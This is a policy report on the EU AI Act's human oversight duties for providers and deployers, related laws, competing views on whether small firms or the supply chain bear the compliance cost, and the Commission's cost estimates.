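# Who Bears the Cost of Mandated Human Oversight in AI Deployments

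## What human oversight rules require, and of whom

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. Several laws now require them where a system's output can affect someone's job, credit or safety. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. Compliance takes money and staff time, and the organisation the law names may not be the one that bears the cost.

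A recruitment agency with twelve staff might buy software to rank job applicants by their CVs. If two hundred people apply for a vacancy, a consultant might telephone the first ten on the list and never read the rest. The AI Act places duties on the software company as the provider and on the agency as the deployer. Under the legal definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* prints alongside the text of the law, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The employer who hired the agency has no duties under these definitions unless it uses the software itself.

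Both parties have duties because the ranking tool is a high-risk system, meaning an AI system in a use that the Act subjects to its main requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can reach that status. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Or it may serve one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as an example. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, reports that the Commission counts a tool as high-risk if it scores or shortlists candidates and its scores are the main input to the decision. Software that only arranges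 CVs in a searchable database falls under an exemption for minor tasks. The Commission also considers that adding a person to the process does not by itself change a system's classification, so the agency cannot avoid the duties by pointing to its consultant.

Under the amended Article 25 (text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An agency that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to score candidates could therefore take on all of a provider's duties. The original developer must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

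### The forms of oversight

A person can oversee an automated process at several points. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the forms of oversight in EU policy to a 2020 Commission paper, which gave four examples.

The strictest form of oversight requires a person to review and approve an output before it takes effect. Software may recommend refusing a welfare benefit, for example, but only an official can refuse it. A looser form lets the output take effect at once but gives a person the power to revise it afterwards, as when a bank's software rejects a credit card application and the applicant asks for a person to review the decision. In a third form, a person monitors the system as it runs and can stop it. In a fourth, engineers build limits into the system's design, so that a driverless car, for instance, halts when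 visibility drops too far for its sensors.

Each form of oversight produces a different kind of cost. Fixed costs, such as writing an oversight procedure or programming a limit into the software, do not grow with the number of decisions a system makes. Per-decision costs, mainly the reviewer's time, arise each time a person reviews an output. Prior approval has high per-decision costs, because ten times as many applications take roughly ten times as many hours to read. Design limits are almost entirely a fixed cost. The cost of review after the event depends on how many people complain, and the cost of live monitoring depends on how many hours the system runs, regardless of how many decisions it makes each hour.

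Regulators do not treat prior human approval of every decision as the norm. AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory agency for AI, distinguishes human participation in every decision cycle, human control over the system's design and operation, and human command, which is the power to decide when to use the system at all. In its non-binding guide, the agency says that participation in every cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, and that the less oversight people can exercise, the more checking and governance a system needs. Griesel and Matschak report that an expert group that advised the Commission before the Act similarly held that intensive testing could make up for limited human supervision. To that extent, oversight and testing are substitutes, and a company will tend to choose whichever is cheaper.

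The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) puts more emphasis on the person doing the oversight. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), its paper on automated decisions, describes real-time oversight as the form that can matter most, because the overseer can still step in before an output takes effect. The paper treats oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions, so including a person in the procedure is not enough.

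### Article 14: what the provider must build

Article 14 of the Act is about the system itself. In the consolidated text of July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The people who do the overseeing must be able to do five things:

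- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

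For the CV tool, this might mean a screen that shows why an applicant scored low, a warning about the kinds of career history the tool performs badly on, and a way to move someone up the list by hand. Most of that is development work that the software company does once, spreading the cost over all its customers.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the provider has to enable the five abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The article sets no general rule for what share of outputs a person must check, so an agency whose consultant reads every CV and one whose consultant samples one in twenty could both argue that they comply. Much of the later disagreement about cost comes from this gap, because an estimate based on glancing at a sample describes a very different workload from one based on reading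 every file carefully.

Article 14(3) also divides the work between provider and deployer. The provider may build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider identifies both kinds of measure before the system goes on sale, which gives it some room to decide which oversight tasks its customers will have.

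Article 14(5) sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use, remote biometric identification, which compares a person's face or other bodily features with stored records to find out who the person is. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Here the law does create a cost for each decision, and requiring two people doubles it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, and they are among the deployers most likely to use these systems heavily.

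The word "effectively" is the hardest part of Article 14 to satisfy, because reviewers who have every formal power may still follow the machine. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency to follow the system. It does not specify how to show that awareness is enough, and the radiology result gives reason to doubt that it is.

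Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways an auditor might check compliance. A checklist would record that a stop button exists, that the overseer has had training, and that someone has warned the overseer about overtrust. An empirical test would observe overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they catch bad outputs and override them correctly. Checklists are cheap but can certify oversight that is ineffective. Empirical tests give better evidence, but they need specialists, the results may not apply to other workplaces, and a company might have to repeat them after each software update or change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum argue that without testable standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that the uncertainty is hardest on small businesses with no compliance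 department. Their position paper has no cost data, but it identifies the choice of method on which the cost of compliance depends. Standard-setters had not settled that choice when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, and the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still a draft.

### Article 26: what the deployer must staff

The provider supplies the controls, and Article 26(2) obliges the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The agency therefore needs a named consultant who can read the scores, has learned where they go wrong and has the authority to set the ranking aside. Support presumably includes time, though the article does not mention it. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the measures the provider has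 indicated.

Overseers may lack the power to change a system's decisions, or have reason not to use it. The EDPS cites Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Employees who can overrule a system may still hesitate, because they may have to answer for rejecting a recommendation that later proves right but can blame the machine if they accept a wrong one. From 2017, police officers in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. The officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

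Small deployers seem to underestimate this duty. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to prove compliance with Article 26(2) commonly point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. This observation is based on practice rather than a survey. If it is right, these firms still face much of the cost of oversight, in training and working hours they have not yet budgeted for.

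Article 26 contains other duties that take staff time. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. They must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. The agency must also tell applicants that it is using such a system on them, and an employer that uses one on its own workforce must tell the workers and their representatives beforehand. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law.

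Article 27 requires some deployers to write an assessment of an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private recruitment agency would not normally be covered.

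### When the duties begin

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed them. Parliament approved the amendment in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) carries the official text. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Neither article exempts small firms, although the amendment eased some of their paperwork.

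The Act's transition rules will affect who bears costs in the first years. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. If the agency's vendor launches its ranking tool in early 2027 and doesn't change the design, both the vendor and the agency may have no obligations under Articles 14 and 26. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Vendors therefore have a good deal of money at stake in how regulators distinguish a significant change from a routine software update.

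The second provision concerns products. The Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products to which Articles 14 and 26 do not directly apply. For other regulated products, including medical devices, the Commission may limit specific requirements where the law on that product already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements. Its power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the provider's oversight duty (Article 14) but not the deployer's (Article 26). A manufacturer could therefore obtain relief while the hospital that buys its product still has the full duty to staff the oversight.

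Article 4, as the Omnibus rewrote it, already requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Other laws that require a person

The agency also has an older duty under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person affected can demand human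 intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

If the software alone decided that nobody would read the CVs of the 190 applicants whom the consultant never considered, the agency may already be in breach of Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A company can comply by having someone genuinely consider each case or, under an exception, by keeping someone available to review cases on request. Having someone consider each case creates a per-decision cost more directly than anything in Article 14 outside biometric identification. Part of what companies spend on human review therefore comes from Article 22 rather than the AI Act, and any estimate of what the Act adds would need to exclude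 it.

The Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a separate bill from the same simplification package as the AI amendment. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* notes that a draft of the member states' first compromise text dropped that change. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but negotiations between the EU institutions were still to come. The existing rule stands until those negotiations finish.

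The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms must also evaluate the systems' effects at least every two years. A worker who challenges a decision can have a person review it and must receive a reasoned reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

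In the United States, the requirements come mainly from the states. In September 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules for businesses under the state's privacy act that use automated technology to make significant decisions, including those on hiring, lending and housing. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology falls outside that definition only if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews the output together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Unlike the AI Act, which gives no such choice for high-risk systems, the rules therefore let a business choose between paying for this kind of human review and paying for the notices, opt-outs and access rights that apply without it.

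All these laws specify who must act. That party may not be the one who bears the cost, which economists call its incidence: who is worse off after prices, wages and contracts have adjusted. The software company may recover the cost of its development work through the licence fee. The agency may pay for the consultant's extra hours out of its profits, or ask the consultant to fit the extra work into the same working day. If it raises its fees instead, the employers who hire through it bear the cost, although Articles 14 and 26 place no duty on them.

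## Three views of who pays

Nobody can yet measure who bears the cost of the AI Act's oversight duties, because the duties do not start until December 2027. People who argue about it rely on cost estimates, experience with earlier laws and what companies expect. Start-up associations and some think tanks think small firms will pay most and large firms will gain protection from competitors. The European Commission and several researchers consider the cost modest, and some defenders of the rules add that the cost would otherwise fall on people harmed by wrong decisions. Trade unionists, and on some questions the small firms' own associations, think a firm's place in the supply chain matters more than its size.

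Much of the recent testimony comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which reports on 15 interviews with companies, associations and civil society groups in September and October 2025, and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers chose participants for variety, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the work. The interviews are good evidence of how companies reason but cannot show how many companies agree. Most interviewees also discussed the Act as a whole, of which human oversight is one part.

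### Small firms pay most

The case for this view starts from fixed costs. A recruitment agency with twelve staff and an international staffing group both need someone to write an oversight procedure, a lawyer to check it and a trainer to explain it. Suppose this costs €20,000 a year. That is 2% of sales for an agency with sales of €1 million, and 0.002% for a group with sales of €1 billion. In practice the group would train more people and write more procedures, which would narrow the gap, but the gap would disappear only if the cost rose in proportion to sales.

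Meissner told the business school ESCP that compliance gets harder the smaller a company is. A huge company can hire ten lawyers to deal with it, which is "expensive and painful" but possible. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana Technologies, told Hacker and colleagues that having to focus on both innovation and compliance is a burden for firms with tight budgets. A start-up in a high-risk field has to hire a regulatory officer as early as its chief technology officer.

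Some of this cost is staff time, which is never invoiced. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the German medical software company Tiplu, had spent about a year and a half working through the Act with one of the firm's machine-learning developers. In a small company, this work takes time away from product development, whereas a large company can leave it to a legal department and keep its engineers on the product.

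Buyers may add to smaller vendors' disadvantage. A representative of Jungheinrich, a large forklift maker, told the researchers that suppliers such as Adobe and Microsoft already offered a solid basis for compliance, while many smaller vendors had "major deficits". Another interviewee, Carsten Kraus, thought a customer like Daimler would have staff to check whether an AI product was lawful, while a smaller customer might be too unsure to buy it. If buyers treat a vendor's size as a sign that its products comply, large vendors can gain sales from a rule that also costs them money. The expected result is higher market concentration, with a few firms holding more of the market's sales. Several companies in the study expected those firms to be American.

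The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, put figures on this argument when the Act was still a proposal. Its report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller 2021), predicted that the law would reduce AI investment in Europe by almost 20%. Mueller's press release gave the figure that politicians and lobbyists remember, a compliance cost of up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a March 2026 opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine by the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, makes a newer version of the claim, putting the initial cost for a 50-worker manufacturer in the hundreds of thousands of euros.

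Start-up associations now put more weight on uncertainty. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, Toffaletti (2025) writes as secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in information technology. By October 2025, only 15 of the 45 technical standards that companies would need had appeared. Without a standard, a firm must either guess what compliance means, and perhaps redo the work, or delay its product. Toffaletti argues that large model developers with compliance teams can absorb the extra work or delay, but SMEs cannot. This fits the fixed-cost reasoning, since a published standard spares hundreds of firms from each paying for a legal opinion.

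Overlapping laws have a similar effect. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) lists duplicate documentation and assessments, and differing enforcement across member states, among the "disproportionate challenges" for AI start-ups. A firm has to learn each set of rules before it knows whether they apply to its product, even if it sells very little.

Opinions differ on how far the Digital Omnibus has helped. ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, welcomes it in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) as an answer to several of its members' concerns. The German AI Association, KIBV (2026), had called parts of the proposal meaningful steps, including the extension of support to small mid-caps, firms that have outgrown SME status but are still much smaller than large companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the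 legal scholar Raposo (2026) describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only gained time. She objects to overregulation and the excessive demands on high-risk systems, which a later deadline leaves in place.

Large technology companies also lobby for lighter rules, which is a difficulty for this view. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from an association whose members include several of the biggest American platforms, calls for a meaningful reduction in regulatory burdens. If the Act shielded these companies from competition, one might expect them to defend it. But a company can lose money under a rule and still lose less than its rivals, so the lobbying doesn't settle whether the Act shields them. The consumer organisation BEUC reaches the opposite conclusion to the small firms' associations. In *Upholding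 consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it predicts that dominant data companies, none of them European, would gain most from looser rules.

There is also some doubt about who speaks for small firms. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, which dates from the negotiations over the Act, repeats a complaint by three members of the European Parliament that large technology companies were using front organisations posing as representatives of start-ups.

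### The cost is modest, and someone pays it anyway

Defenders of the rules count as the Act's cost only what a company spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. In 2021, Commission staff excluded quality management systems from their cost estimate. These systems are the documented procedures a firm uses to ensure that its products meet the rules. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the staff reasoned that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including the cost would be "misleading".

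In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, Haataja and Bryson (2022) reviewed the Commission's estimates and found most of them reasonable and in line with their practical experience. Those estimates included a few thousand euros a year for a deployer's human oversight. Meeri Haataja runs Saidot, a Finnish company that sells AI governance software, so she has both direct knowledge of compliance work and a commercial interest in it. Joanna Bryson is a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin.

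Haataja and Bryson also note that the Commission expected only 5 to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, and that most providers of those systems would be able to assess their own compliance. In their view, the documentation the proposal required was close to what good engineers already keep. Organisations with working data protection procedures could adapt them, and the Act would prompt some of the others to start risk management that was long overdue. They thought costs could become disproportionate if lawmakers required outside checks on many more systems. Their judgement applies to the 2021 proposal and does not cover later changes to the text.

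Some companies describe their own position similarly. Empion, a German company in the same business as the CV tool's vendor, began preparing early. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, told Hacker and colleagues that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that documentation had always been part of good engineering at Empion. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German risk-management rules for banks.

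N26 still complained of having to document the same work twice, and asked the authorities to add the missing requirements, such as human oversight, to the existing banking rules. Soeder also called human oversight the only "really new" element for heavily regulated industries such as healthcare and finance. Existing practice may therefore reduce the cost of risk management and paperwork much more than the cost of oversight, although Article 22 of the GDPR already requires some human review.

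This view also includes the cost of having no oversight. If the CV tool misreads a career break and ranks a good candidate 150th, that candidate loses an interview and perhaps a job. Neither the vendor nor the agency records the loss in its accounts. When the agency pays a consultant to catch the error, it takes on a cost that the candidate would otherwise have borne. Seen this way, part of the compliance bill is a transfer, and counting only companies' spending exaggerates the burden on society.

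The consultancy ADC, quoted by CFOtech UK, similarly argues that weak oversight in medical triage, hiring, fraud checks and public services can harm people long before any legal deadline arrives. The argument depends on reviewers catching enough errors to matter. If they follow the machine, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment tended to do, the company pays for the review and the mistake still harms the patient or applicant.

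Digital rights groups make a political version of the argument. Michael Kolain, head of policy at the German organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, asked in his interview with Hacker and colleagues what kind of innovation the critics wanted, and for whom. He wanted the authorities to enforce the Act as adopted and then see where it needed adjusting. The European Commission has moved towards its critics since 2021. In its reply to an advisory committee's opinion on the Omnibus, it describes its aim as reducing administrative burdens while upholding fundamental rights.

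Researchers connected with the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, go further and argue that small firms can benefit from the rules. In *SMEs Worldwide Must Prepare Now for Europe’s New Ambitious AI Regulation*, Küsters (2025) accepts that the Act is a significant challenge for SMEs, but argues that a firm that analyses its training data for bias, as the Act requires, should end up with a more accurate product and a better reputation. In *How SMEs Can Prepare for the EU’s AI Regulations*, Küsters and Waber (2025) likewise present complex regulation as an opportunity for smaller businesses to "win on compliance".

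This is plausible for data quality, where the same work satisfies the law and improves the product. It is less obvious for the hours a deployer spends on review, which may bring in no extra customers. Buyers must also be able to recognise a compliant product, and Soeder saw little expertise on the customer side. Zerhusen described a worse problem, in which firms that took the Act seriously were spending heavily on it while others ignored it because no authority was enforcing it yet. A careful firm gains from the rules only if its competitors have to follow them too. On this argument, small firms have a reason to want prompt enforcement, though most of their associations request the opposite.

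### The cost moves along the supply chain

People who stress the supply chain care about whether an organisation controls an AI system's design or has to work with the result. A large hospital that buys an AI system has a legal department, but it cannot redesign the system. It has to arrange its staff's work around whatever the manufacturer supplies, much as the twelve-person recruitment agency does. Many organisations are in this position. In a 2020 survey for the Commission, cited by Haataja and Bryson, 60% of organisations named ready-made software or systems as a source of their AI.

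The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which speaks for 45,000 firms, argued that the developer of a general-purpose AI model, one that companies can adapt to many uses, can make it compliant once before selling access, whereas every customer would have to do the work if the law left it to them. A handful of developers can afford to build such models, and hundreds of smaller companies may build products on each one. The Alliance added that a small firm that reaches a model over the internet could not do some of the work. It cannot inspect the training data, write the full technical documentation or vouch for the developer's risk management, so it would have to rely on the developer's good faith.

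The final Act placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, but gaps in information sharing remain. According to CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, the Act does not require developers and the firms that build on or use their models to tell each other about serious incidents, except for the most powerful models. A small company might therefore learn of a fault only when it harms one of the company's own customers. EuroCommerce, the retailers' association, says that deployers often lack the information to judge, when they buy a system, whether it suits them and who will be responsible for what. It wants providers to share their risk classification documents in advance.

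Moving every duty to the developer would not solve this. The Jungheinrich representative described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to Hacker and colleagues: a provider cannot tell a deployer everything it needs to know, because the provider does not know how the deployer will use the system. BMW pointed to the reverse problem, that a company that retrains a model heavily enough may take on duties, such as disclosures about cybersecurity, that only the original developer can fulfil. Firms at different points in the chain each feel they are doing someone else's share, and Jarek Kutylowski, who heads the translation company DeepL, objected that legislators were already "shifting responsibility onto developers".

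Trade unionists also consider the people who work with the system. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift driver whose vehicle uses AI to detect collisions and brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise a person, and the driver brakes by hand a few metres before impact. No warning explains the failure, and the driver and safety representative have no record from which to work out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault.

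In this example, the driver provides the human oversight, whatever the role is formally called. Ståhl and Romani want accountability to stay with those who "design, manufacture, and deploy" the technology, so they object to the Omnibus because it removes machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machinery. Until then, manufacturers can use standards developed under the AI Act, but those standards cannot create protections that the law lacks.

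Their article concerns safety and responsibility and does not estimate costs. It is relevant to who bears the cost because a worker who makes up for a missing safeguard puts in extra effort and may take the blame, and neither appears in a compliance budget. Doctors have raised a similar concern about training. CPME's *Proposed amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the body that represents Europe's national medical associations, backed amendments to keep providers and deployers responsible for their staff's understanding of AI. Without that duty, more doctors might have had to learn the systems in their own time. The final Omnibus kept a weaker version of it.

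People who reason from the supply chain disagree about who should bear the cost. The SME associations want developers of large models to bear more of it, which would relieve the recruitment agency. The unions also want to hold deployers responsible, including the agency, which would get no relief from passing the problem to its consultant.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance belongs to this camp and also says, through Toffaletti, that small firms pay most. The two positions are compatible because small technology firms often build on larger firms' models, but they conflict when a small software company sells to a large hospital. The software company is worse off if the burden depends on size. If it depends on position, the burden falls more on the hospital and its nurses, whom relief for small firms would not help.

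### What the three camps accept

Almost everyone in the debate supports the purpose of the Act. Toffaletti calls its goals worthy of support. In a position paper of February 2026, ACT asked for a phased start but wanted to maintain "accountability for high-risk uses". The software company SAP told Hacker and colleagues that, if there had to be regulation, it preferred one European law to 27 national ones. One exception is Kraus, who thought regulating AI in Europe alone would be a disaster for its economy.

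Defenders of the rules also accept that small firms have less capacity to comply. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that when the Commission justified the Omnibus, it acknowledged that disproportionate costs could keep smaller companies out of the AI market. Haataja and Bryson say the GDPR erred in failing to differentiate its costs, which put smaller businesses at a disadvantage. Kolain opposed a general delay but could imagine two years without strict enforcement for SMEs.

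There is similar agreement that unfinished rules are expensive. In its Omnibus proposal, the European Commission warned that missing standards and late appointments of national authorities could significantly increase compliance costs. The president of SMEunited, an association of small businesses, said much the same in EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). People disagree about who caused the delay. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that companies had contributed to the delay and that it was somewhat hypocritical of them to cite it as a reason to reopen the law.

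Overlap between laws is another shared complaint. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper that preceded the Hacker study, concludes that the main obstacle for companies is the AI Act's overlap with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, rather than the Act itself.

This agreement has not made the Omnibus popular. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that businesses find the EU's wider simplification programme too slow and complicated, while digital rights groups think it goes too far.

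### Where they part

Five questions divide the camps, and the answers would change who ought to get relief.

- How large is the bill? Mueller's estimate for an SME is many times what Haataja and Bryson considered reasonable. Much of the gap comes from whether to count a quality management system that a firm may already have. For the economy as a whole, Mueller told ITIF, the debate turns on what fraction of AI systems the law treats as high-risk.

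- Is it a fixed cost or a per-decision cost? The claim that small firms pay most requires a largely fixed cost. One European AI company told Hacker and colleagues that American employers would fully automate performance reviews within two years while European ones kept "huge HR departments" to do them. That cost grows with the number of employees, so it would weigh on large employers as well.

- Who can pass it on? Haataja and Bryson expected providers to write contracts that limit how customers use a system and commit them to proper oversight. Soeder has seen pressure in the other direction, from tenders that require a supplier to promise compliance with all present and future law. The outcome may depend on bargaining power, and a small firm could lose out as either buyer or seller.

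- What did past regulation do? The GDPR and the EU's rules on medical devices also imposed procedures on firms of every size. Critics cite both as warnings. Haataja and Bryson point to the Digital Services Act, a later EU law on online platforms, as a case where the Commission took more care to keep compliance costs down.

- Can duties follow risk instead of size? ACT wants obligations to reflect both. Haataja and Bryson want them to reflect the scale of a system's impact too, and ask what should happen when a start-up's product reaches 40 million people while its purpose stays the same. Several companies in the Hacker study doubted that anyone can fix a system's risk in advance, because it depends on how the deployer uses it.

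## The official cost estimates and the dispute over them

The Commission expected human oversight to cost a few thousand euros a year, while critics quote €400,000 for a small firm's compliance with the Act. Both figures go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which a team from CEPS, a Brussels research institute, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for the Commission. The study estimated the cost of five planned requirements, including human oversight. The team finished it in April 2021, the month the Commission published its proposal, but worked from a 2020 policy paper, so the estimate is for a general idea of oversight, not for the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

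### A tenth of a data scientist

The team used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for estimating what a rule costs businesses. The analyst lists the tasks the rule creates, estimates how many minutes each takes, and multiplies the time by an hourly wage. The wage here was €32, the Eurostat rate for the information and communication sector. The team applied the method to an imaginary average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, then added purchases and new staff. For human oversight, the sum looks like this:

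| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff | A tenth of a full-time data scientist for a year | €6,400 |
| Software | Purchase of additional software | €500 |
| Administrative time | 27 hours at €32: 10 on hiring, 9 on software upgrades, 8 on training | €864 |
| Total | | €7,764 |

More than four-fifths of the total is salary. The total does not depend on how many decisions the system makes, so it is the same for a CV tool that ranks 200 applicants a year as for one that ranks 200,000. A tenth of a post is about four hours a week, which might be enough to watch for faults and investigate odd results. It would not be enough for a person to approve every output of a high-volume system, although the policy paper listed such approval as one possible form of oversight.

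Renda and colleagues themselves found the requirement hard to fit into standard tables because its scope and the type of oversight it would demand were so uncertain. They did not know how many existing systems had too little oversight, or whether companies would have to redesign their products. Their estimate includes nothing for redesign beyond €500 of software and nine hours on upgrades. For a vendor whose ranking tool cannot show why an applicant scored low, redesign could be the largest expense.

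Most of the experts at a workshop in October 2020 also thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the oversight estimate to about €15,000. The team left out fees for lawyers and consultants because they vary so much between companies. It found hourly rates from €250 to €1,600, and five hours at the top rate would cost more than the whole allowance for oversight. However, companies expected to need lawyers mainly for the rules on data, records and information.

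Together, the five requirements come to €29,277 per system, or 17% of its development cost. Robustness and accuracy account for €10,733, record-keeping for €4,390, information for users for €3,627 and training data for €2,763. Oversight accounts for the remaining €7,764, about a quarter of the total.

The team expected companies to do some of this work without a law, which would bring the average down to €18,629 by 2025. It based the discount on how much data each industry handles, assuming that data-heavy industries were better prepared. But a company can handle data well and still have nobody ready to overrule its software. If oversight is the new element for healthcare and finance, as Soeder of Tiplu says, a general discount understates its cost in those industries.

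### How the Commission divided the bill

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, uses the study's figures but reaches a much lower headline cost. Commission staff moved the €7,764 for oversight from the supplier of the system to its user, whom the final Act calls the deployer. They excluded the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy because a company has to make sure its product works anyway. That left a little over €10,000 for the supplier. They then subtracted about a third to account for existing practice, which brought the estimate to between €6,000 and €7,000 per system.

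Staff justified the transfer by describing oversight as "overwhelmingly an operating cost" for the user. This fits Article 26, which requires the deployer to assign people to the task. It fits Article 14 less well, because the provider has to design the warnings, override controls and stop button. The Commission's figures cover the person who oversees the system, but the supplier's share includes no separate amount for any of these features.

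The European Commission estimated that human oversight would cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about a tenth of a full-time post. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) repeats the figure as the annual cost of "time spent on ensuring human oversight where this is appropriate". Neither passage specifies whether the amount applies to each system or to the whole organisation.

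A table annexed to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) is more specific, listing the €5,000 to €8,000 as a recurring cost "per application". The Board, an internal body that checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, took the table from a draft of this one. The per-application reading fits the study, which estimated oversight for a single system. A hospital with 20 high-risk systems would then pay €100,000 to €160,000 a year.

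Commission staff took their estimates from the study's chapter on costs, so the Commission's range does not independently support the study's figure. Both documents assume that oversight takes a tenth of a post, or four hours a week. The twelve-person recruitment agency has no data scientist and would have to use one of its consultants. If its sales are €1 million a year, the Commission's range equals 0.5 to 0.8% of that. The cost would be noticeable but hardly ruinous, provided that four hours a week is enough.

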